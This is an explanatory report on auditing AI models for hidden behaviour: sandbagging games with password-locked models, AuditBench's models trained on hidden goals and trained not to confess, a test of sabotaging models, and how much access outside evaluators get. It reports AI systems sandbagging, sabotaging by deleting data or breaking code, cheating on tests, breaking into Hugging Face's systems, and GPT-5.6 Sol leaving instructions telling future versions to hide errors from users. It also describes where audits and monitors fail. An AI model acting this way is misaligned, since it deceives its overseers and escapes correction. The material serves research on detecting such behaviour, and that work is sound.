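The probes did better than the blue team realised. Cedar's deception scores were high on many tests, and no other model showed such a consistent pattern. But the probes also reacted to Baobab's double negatives. The team could not correct for this, so it gave the probes little weight and concluded that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. The probes failed on Oak, which the team noticed when it instructed Oak to sandbag and its deception scores didn't rise.

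The team changed its verdict on Cedar after fine-tuning it on a single correct answer from a stronger model, which raised its scores above those it reached with the password. The team ran out of time before trying this on Oak's hacking challenges. The researchers later found that one demonstration would have raised Oak's score on them by about 35 percentage points, while the password raised it by only 13. The size of the gain from such training therefore does not measure how much a model was holding back.

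Some benign models also improved. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, so the team kept suspecting it. On noughts and crosses, most models reached nearly 100% after one demonstration, because the opponent always made the same replies and the models could copy the demonstrated moves.

One demonstration was therefore better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. A developer who wants to know how dangerous a model could be needs only the higher score, but to find out whether the model was hiding something, an auditor has to explain why the scores differ.

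For some models, the demonstration also has to come from the task being tested. Demonstrations from other tasks did not raise Oak's score on the hacking challenges, although a demonstration using a science question raised Cedar's by 17 points. Auditors may have no correct demonstration for open-ended work such as research.

Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag to pursue a goal. But password-locked models may also be harder to catch, because the red team trained the sandbagging in directly and the models had no need to reason about it. A model that decides to sandbag might reveal this in its chain of thought.

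The results also depend as much on the models being audited as on the methods. In an earlier trial game of 40 person-hours, transcript analysis and prompting were enough for the team to catch one of two simpler sandbagging models, raise some suspicion of the other and clear all three benign ones. None of the benign models had distracting habits, and the sandbagging model the team caught made some obviously deliberate mistakes.

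### Fifty-six models and one investigator

AuditBench allows a more systematic comparison of tools. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in many ordinary answers, while others appear only in particular situations. One group of models subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but behaves normally with everyone else.

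Sheshadri and colleagues trained four models to have each behaviour, two on example conversations and two on invented documents that describe a model with that behaviour. They then trained all four not to confess. In each pair, one model learned by imitating answers that didn't reveal the behaviour. The other was trained with a method called KTO, which also penalises confessions and was more effective.

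The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could write up to 25,000 tokens during an audit, not counting tool output, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if a second model judged any of the ten correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tools.

This scoring is more generous than the sandbagging game's. The investigator knew that every model had a hidden behaviour, and it was not penalised for nine wrong guesses. AuditBench therefore measures how often an auditor finds a real problem, but not how often it would report a problem in a benign model.

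The table gives the success rates across all 56 models. Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's answer. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message. In text completion, it continues raw text outside any conversation. In the "scaffolded" versions, a helper model writes up to 100 varied inputs at once and returns all the results.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
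|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Results from Anthropic's Petri tool | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The five white-box tools were two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles (which describe activations in words) and the logit lens, which shows what the model would predict partway through its computation. On models that learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, these tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had the same milder training but learned from conversations, the rate rose only from 33.5% to 34.4%. On the KTO models, the tools lowered the success rate slightly, by 3.5 percentage points for models that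 learned from documents and 3.8 for those that learned from conversations.

The best black-box tool also depended on how the model was trained. On models trained on documents, scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of audits with the milder training and 82.6% with KTO. On KTO models trained on conversations, no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. An overall ranking of tools therefore depends on the mix of models in the benchmark, and nobody knows which mix best resembles a future model with a real hidden aim.

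### Why good tools did not help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the investigator. They collected a tool's output on fixed prompts and had a model guess the hidden behaviour from that output alone, or judge whether the output contained strong evidence of the behaviour. Some tools that did well on these tests didn't help the investigator. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

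The investigator often ignored useful tools or used them badly. It never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the audits that offered it. When it could prefill the start of the model's answer, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway. The scaffolded tools helped because they produced varied inputs automatically.

Other tools distracted the investigator from better lines of inquiry. When it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often, and in half of those audits it used its questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. It recognised models that care strongly about animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits with chat alone, but in only 37 with Petri. Petri did help it recognise models that defer to users who are wrong, raising the count from 17 to 41. Steering towards honesty was more misleading, because the steered models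 often admitted to faults they didn't have.

Sometimes the investigator saw the right evidence but failed to draw the correct conclusion from it. One type of model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder found features about the format of competitive programming problems, which pointed towards this behaviour. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but never tested for cheating.

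Evidence can also get lost when an agent summarises its own work. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lightweight version of Anthropic's audit for new models. They prepared five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They trained three of these to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide this from an audit.

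Petri produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and one researcher had two hours to study the results. He classified all five models correctly and was more than 97% confident in identifying each of the three saboteurs. Petri's overall reports and average scores exposed only one of them. Its summaries of individual transcripts had almost always flagged the sabotage, but this evidence was hard to spot among thousands of transcripts with milder signs of bad behaviour. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour.

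He needed only the models' written output, including their reasoning. Two of the saboteurs committed blatant sabotage in fewer than 1% of ordinary coding requests from users, but Petri creates its own scenarios and still found examples. The saboteurs were easier to expose than intended because they also misbehaved on some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic. But the benign versions behaved worse than Anthropic's released models, which made the saboteurs stand out less.

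### Why black-box tools won

Black-box tools performed best on AuditBench, even though the earlier bounds show that an auditor who sees only outputs can miss a dangerous model. Those bounds concern triggers that are rare or impossible to predict, while many AuditBench behaviours are neither rare nor unpredictable. If a model flatters the user in half of its answers, an auditor who asks five questions has a 97% chance of seeing it. Using ordinary chat, the investigator reliably found flattery, self-promotion and attempts at emotional bonding.

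Chat was often enough because it could reveal common behaviours. White-box tools may have failed to help with the behaviours that chat missed partly because of the prompts used. The sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and logit lens all read activations from 50 generic prompts. If a model behaves differently only towards Anthropic researchers, its activations on other prompts may not show it, and none of the white-box tools helped to find that behaviour. Srivastava's white-box auditor has samples from real use, which would include the triggers.

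Generic prompts can be enough, though. Some models express scepticism about AI regulation only when a user discusses specific legislation. On the document-trained version with milder training against confession, the investigator found this behaviour in one of 16 audits with chat alone, eight with sparse autoencoders, 14 with activation oracles, and 15 each with scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion.

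Many users also can't run the winning tools, because these rely on prefilling and raw text completion, which count as black-box access but may not be offered by an ordinary chat service. The plain versions of these tools did no better than chat, so the access wasn't sufficient by itself. AuditBench doesn't include a tool that writes ordinary chat questions in bulk from the investigator's hints, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the special access and how much from the helper model. Text completion's strong results on models trained on raw documents suggest that the access did matter, since continuing raw text is a natural way to bring out what those models had learned.

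A more capable investigator might have used the white-box tools better. The missed clue about programming problems fits this explanation, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve. But they report results only for Claude Haiku 4.5, so this is still a guess.

The data better support a simpler explanation, that some of the white-box tools were poor. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) replaced AuditBench's honesty steering with an improved version and tested it on the document-trained models. The investigator then found the hidden behaviour in about 83% to 91% of audits, compared with 35% to 39% using the original steering tool and 42% to 44% using none. Scaffolded text completion did about as well on the same kind of model. The test did not include models trained on conversations, which are harder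 to audit.

*Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports better results on AuditBench than any earlier white-box or black-box tool. An introspection adapter is a small set of extra parameters that makes a model describe the behaviours it has learned, and an auditor can't add one through a chat interface. The success of black-box tools in the original comparison therefore reflects the tools available at the time more than the limits of each kind of access.

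### How far the test models resemble real ones

All the hidden properties in these games came from deliberate training. Sheshadri and colleagues note that such narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model, which may make the behaviour easier to find than behaviour that develops gradually during ordinary training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a study of explanations of model behaviour, says it is unclear whether a tool that helps in auditing games would help as much with naturally occurring behaviours. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) concludes that interpretability results depend strongly on how researchers trained the test model, and the differences between AuditBench's four versions suggest the same.

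Training can also fail to produce the intended behaviour, or add others. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its stated behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the ordinary Qwen3-14B. Only seven passed. An auditor who misses a behaviour that a model hardly shows has therefore not necessarily made a mistake. The paper's fine-tuning method worked on all seven, but this doesn't show how well it would work on the other six.

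Sheshadri and colleagues found that their first KTO models sometimes continued an answer by inventing the user's reply. Faulty training data had caused this unintended behaviour, so they corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated their experiments. In the worst-affected model, the share of responses flagged for invented replies fell from 66.3% to 0.6%.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that a good test model should keep its general abilities, so that it still resembles the models auditors care about. Three of the retrained AuditBench models kept about 95% of the original's performance on instruction-following tests. But they sometimes wandered off topic or invented facts, which could distract an investigator or provide a clue that a normal model would not.

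The evidence comes from few base models and few people. AuditBench's main results and both password-locked models in the final sandbagging game are based on Llama 3.3 70B. The human results come from four teams in the first game, one blue team in the sandbagging game and one researcher in the sabotage game. Nobody has run the same human audit many times with different access, so these games can't show how much more often people succeed when they can see inside a model.

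## What outside auditors are given in practice

As of January 2024, Casper and colleagues knew of no outside audit of a leading proprietary model in which the developer gave the auditor more than black-box access and a few documents, such as a model card (a short published description of the model). They argue that a rigorous audit needs more than this.

An auditor who can't try every input has to guess which ones matter, and often misses backdoors and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). The auditor also can't test the parts of a system separately. If a service refuses a dangerous request, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter around it, and the filter gives no protection once someone runs the model without it. The results depend on the auditor's choice of questions, and a developer who knows the questions can fix those answers without fixing the underlying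 fault. Casper and colleagues add that methods for explaining a decision from inputs and outputs alone are often unreliable. This matters in places such as the EU, where people harmed by an automated decision may have a right to an explanation.

Cen and Alur argue that black-box access is the minimum every auditor should have, and that it has advantages of its own. The auditor observes what the system does, so the evidence is indisputably about that system, whereas inferring behaviour from code or training data is less certain. The company doesn't have to reveal its algorithms or data. The same audit still works after the developer changes its training method, and it is cheap enough to repeat continually. It can also cover situations that have not yet come up.

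The first of these advantages depends on the company answering the audit with the model it serves to users. Cen and Alur also acknowledge that black-box audits can't show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both hold that some audits need more than black-box access, but they differ on how to decide when. Cen and Alur want the auditor to state a hypothesis and work out what evidence would test it. They think access to the whole training process is often unnecessary, because an audit procedure meant for many systems can't be tailored to each one. Casper and colleagues recommend deeper access whenever the stakes call for more scrutiny.

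They also have different audits in mind. Cen and Alur's case study is a New York City law that requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. A large difference in how a tool treats two groups appears in its ordinary answers, so an auditor can measure it with a modest number of queries. Casper and colleagues are more concerned with unusual failures in the most advanced models, and an auditor could send a password-locked model millions of queries without seeing such a failure.

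In May 2026, Apollo Research and AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, proposed a standard they call access parity, under which outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what a company's own evaluators used. The company could refuse only by showing that the access is unnecessary or that an alternative would work as well. For example, if a company suppresses a model's awareness of being tested during its own audits, it would have to offer outside evaluators a version of the model with the same adjustment.

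Besides parity, the proposal sets a minimum level of access: raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, activations, the relevant tools and versions of the model with reduced safeguards. The minimum would matter if the company did no such tests itself, since parity alone would then not help an outsider. Apollo has an interest in the outcome, since it says it works with all the frontier AI companies on testing before release.

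### What the rules require

Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to Apollo Research, adequate access for in-house evaluators under Appendix 3.4 includes the chain of thought and, "as appropriate", activations, gradients and logits (the scores from which a model calculates its output probabilities). The words "as appropriate" leave room for dispute. Appendix 3.5 covers independent outside evaluators, and Apollo wants guidelines on what counts as state-of-the-art access for them.

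The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can request access to the model through an interface or by other technical means, including source code. Only the Commission holds these powers, so a private auditor can't use them to demand access.

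The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026 that commits them to independent external auditors. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what they publish.

### Access before the pledges

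By 2025, some evaluators were receiving more than a chat interface. OpenAI gave outside testers secure access to early checkpoints of GPT-5 (versions saved during development). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk of its models sabotaging the company. METR received the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees.

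For a later review, described in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and supplied five passages that it had removed from the public version of its February 2026 risk report. This kind of access lets an evaluator check whether the evidence supports the company's argument, but the company produced most of that evidence itself.

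Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI later took part in a broader pilot assessment, which METR reported in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It covered AI agents used inside the companies between 16 February and 16 March. According to METR's posts, collected in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, all four companies let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over its report. METR stated that the companies had withheld no further information important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

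In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught this incident, because it arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage inside the company long before its release. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every place where the model runs, which an evaluator can't learn from the model alone.

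According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, while still in training, began leaving instructions telling its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. An evaluator who receives only the finished model can't see when such behaviour began or what rewarded it.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. The two companies have since taken different approaches.

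Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing what they cover.

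METR's access is the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge.

OpenAI announced four pilot assessments on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists the assessors as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a non-profit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that develops interpretability tools). The terms of the assessments appear in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the announcements at length. The table combines these sources with the news reports on Apollo's pilot and on Anthropic's evaluators.

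| Evaluator and company | What the evaluator can examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, much as Anthropic's risk assessment teams can | No customer data, privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August 2026 risk report | Narrow scope, and approval needed to publish |
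| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Relevant code and data, training results with available reasoning text and rewards, and answers from checkpoints | Four months, with agreed claims, models and periods, and approved staff only |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | That run only, in the first phase |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models with raw reasoning text, selected internal tests, many transcripts and safety documents | Six weeks, and no published results on internal-only models |
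| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internals of models during training | Results mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The OpenAI pilots give outsiders things that no chat interface offers, such as checkpoints and the rewards a model received in training, but less access than an employee has. Transluce describes its own access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Its published terms list raw reasoning text but not fine-tuning or activations, both of which are on Apollo and AVERI's list of minimum requirements. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assessment is less expansive than the one METR proposed.

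Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. She says such conversations help evaluators find their blind spots. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. The company expects to deepen the relationships over time.

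Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired see the programme as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. thezvi agrees that the terms fall well short of the promise, though he welcomes the pilots and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners. He notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

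A public dispute followed in early December. Alex Meinke of Apollo wrote that OpenAI was treating "part of the training of one model" as the whole scope of the evaluation. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give, that negotiations were still open and that Apollo could ask for more. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), neither side publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused. Outsiders therefore can't tell exactly where OpenAI's limit on access lies.

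The scope matters because Apollo has to assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Records from one stage of one model's training are direct evidence on the first claim, but only for that model. They can't show what other models did while OpenAI's staff were using them. Researchers at Nightingale expect Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

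Even with full logs, the claim about internal use would be hard to establish. Suppose Apollo read 3,000 randomly chosen internal sessions and found no attempt at subversion. By the rule of three, it could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than one session in 1,000 contained an attempt it would have recognised. A million sessions could still include nearly 1,000 such sessions. An automated search could cover every session, but it would find only the kinds of attempt it could recognise.

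Because Anthropic excludes customer data from what it shares with METR, METR can't estimate a model's failure rate in public use by replaying customers' requests or averaging over them. For the risk that an agent sabotages its own developer, however, the relevant deployment is the company's internal use, so records of that use are samples from the right distribution.

Some outside work has already produced findings a company might not have reached alone. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. This exercise was separate from the embedded pilots, whose results were still pending in early December.

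### Who chooses and pays

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Cen and Alur call auditors "external" if the audited organisation hires them and "third-party" if it does not. Most embedded evaluators fall between the two, because even those who take no fee depend on the company for access.

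Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Anthropic will pay directly for work by Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators has published an open letter against this kind of arrangement, arguing that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess.

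### Time and computing budgets

Short test periods and query limits restrict what an evaluator can find, particularly with AI agents, where a single test can take hours. If each run took eight hours and the company let an auditor have 50 runs going at once, six weeks of continuous testing would produce 6,300 runs. If none contained a failure, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below about 1 in 2,100. Reading the transcripts at ten minutes each would take a team of six people, each working 40 hours a week, more than four weeks.

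Investigators of the Hugging Face attack faced this problem with much less time. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

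A company can give evaluators more time by letting them start on an early checkpoint, but their results apply to that checkpoint, and the released model may behave differently after more training. An auditor can test whether the released model's answers have changed, but would probably miss a change that affects only rare inputs. Evaluators who work inside the company can test later checkpoints too, if the agreed scope includes them.

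### Trade secrets and what readers learn

Information that a company regards as a trade secret may also be important for judging a model's risks. Channel NewsAsia reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks, though Anthropic became more open during negotiations. METR's proposal asks developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access.

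Restrictions on publication can make a model look safer to the public than it does to the evaluator. Transluce will examine at least one internal-only model but can't publish results about it. If it found serious deception in that model and none in the released ones, its public report would contain only the reassuring results. The full findings would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can say publicly whether the restrictions affected its conclusions, and it will list which access requests OpenAI approved or declined.

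Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Readers can therefore see that evidence is missing, but they still have to trust Apollo's account of how much it matters.

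### Protecting the weights

Companies also worry that deeper access will make a model's weights easier to steal. Casper and colleagues suggest safeguards such as restricted interfaces, secure research sites and legal arrangements like those for audits in other industries. If the company keeps the weights on its own servers and gives auditors "de facto white-box" access, auditors can use every white-box technique that Casper and colleagues list except copying the weights.

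Embedded evaluation relies on the same idea, since the evaluators work on the company's premises and use its devices. But the company may be able to record the tests, so evaluators who want to reuse their tests need an agreement about what the company may keep.

Access to a model without its usual safeguards carries a different risk. OpenAI disclosed incidents in which its models reached the public internet during cybersecurity tests by outside evaluators. In one case, the UK AI Security Institute had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking requests to measure the model's underlying ability, and had allowed internet access so that the agents could find their own tools, as a real attacker would. In another, the testing company Irregular had meant to isolate its exercises from the internet. An auditor can reduce this risk by isolating the test environment more thoroughly, but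 the test then becomes less like a real attack, and the model may more easily recognise that it is being tested.
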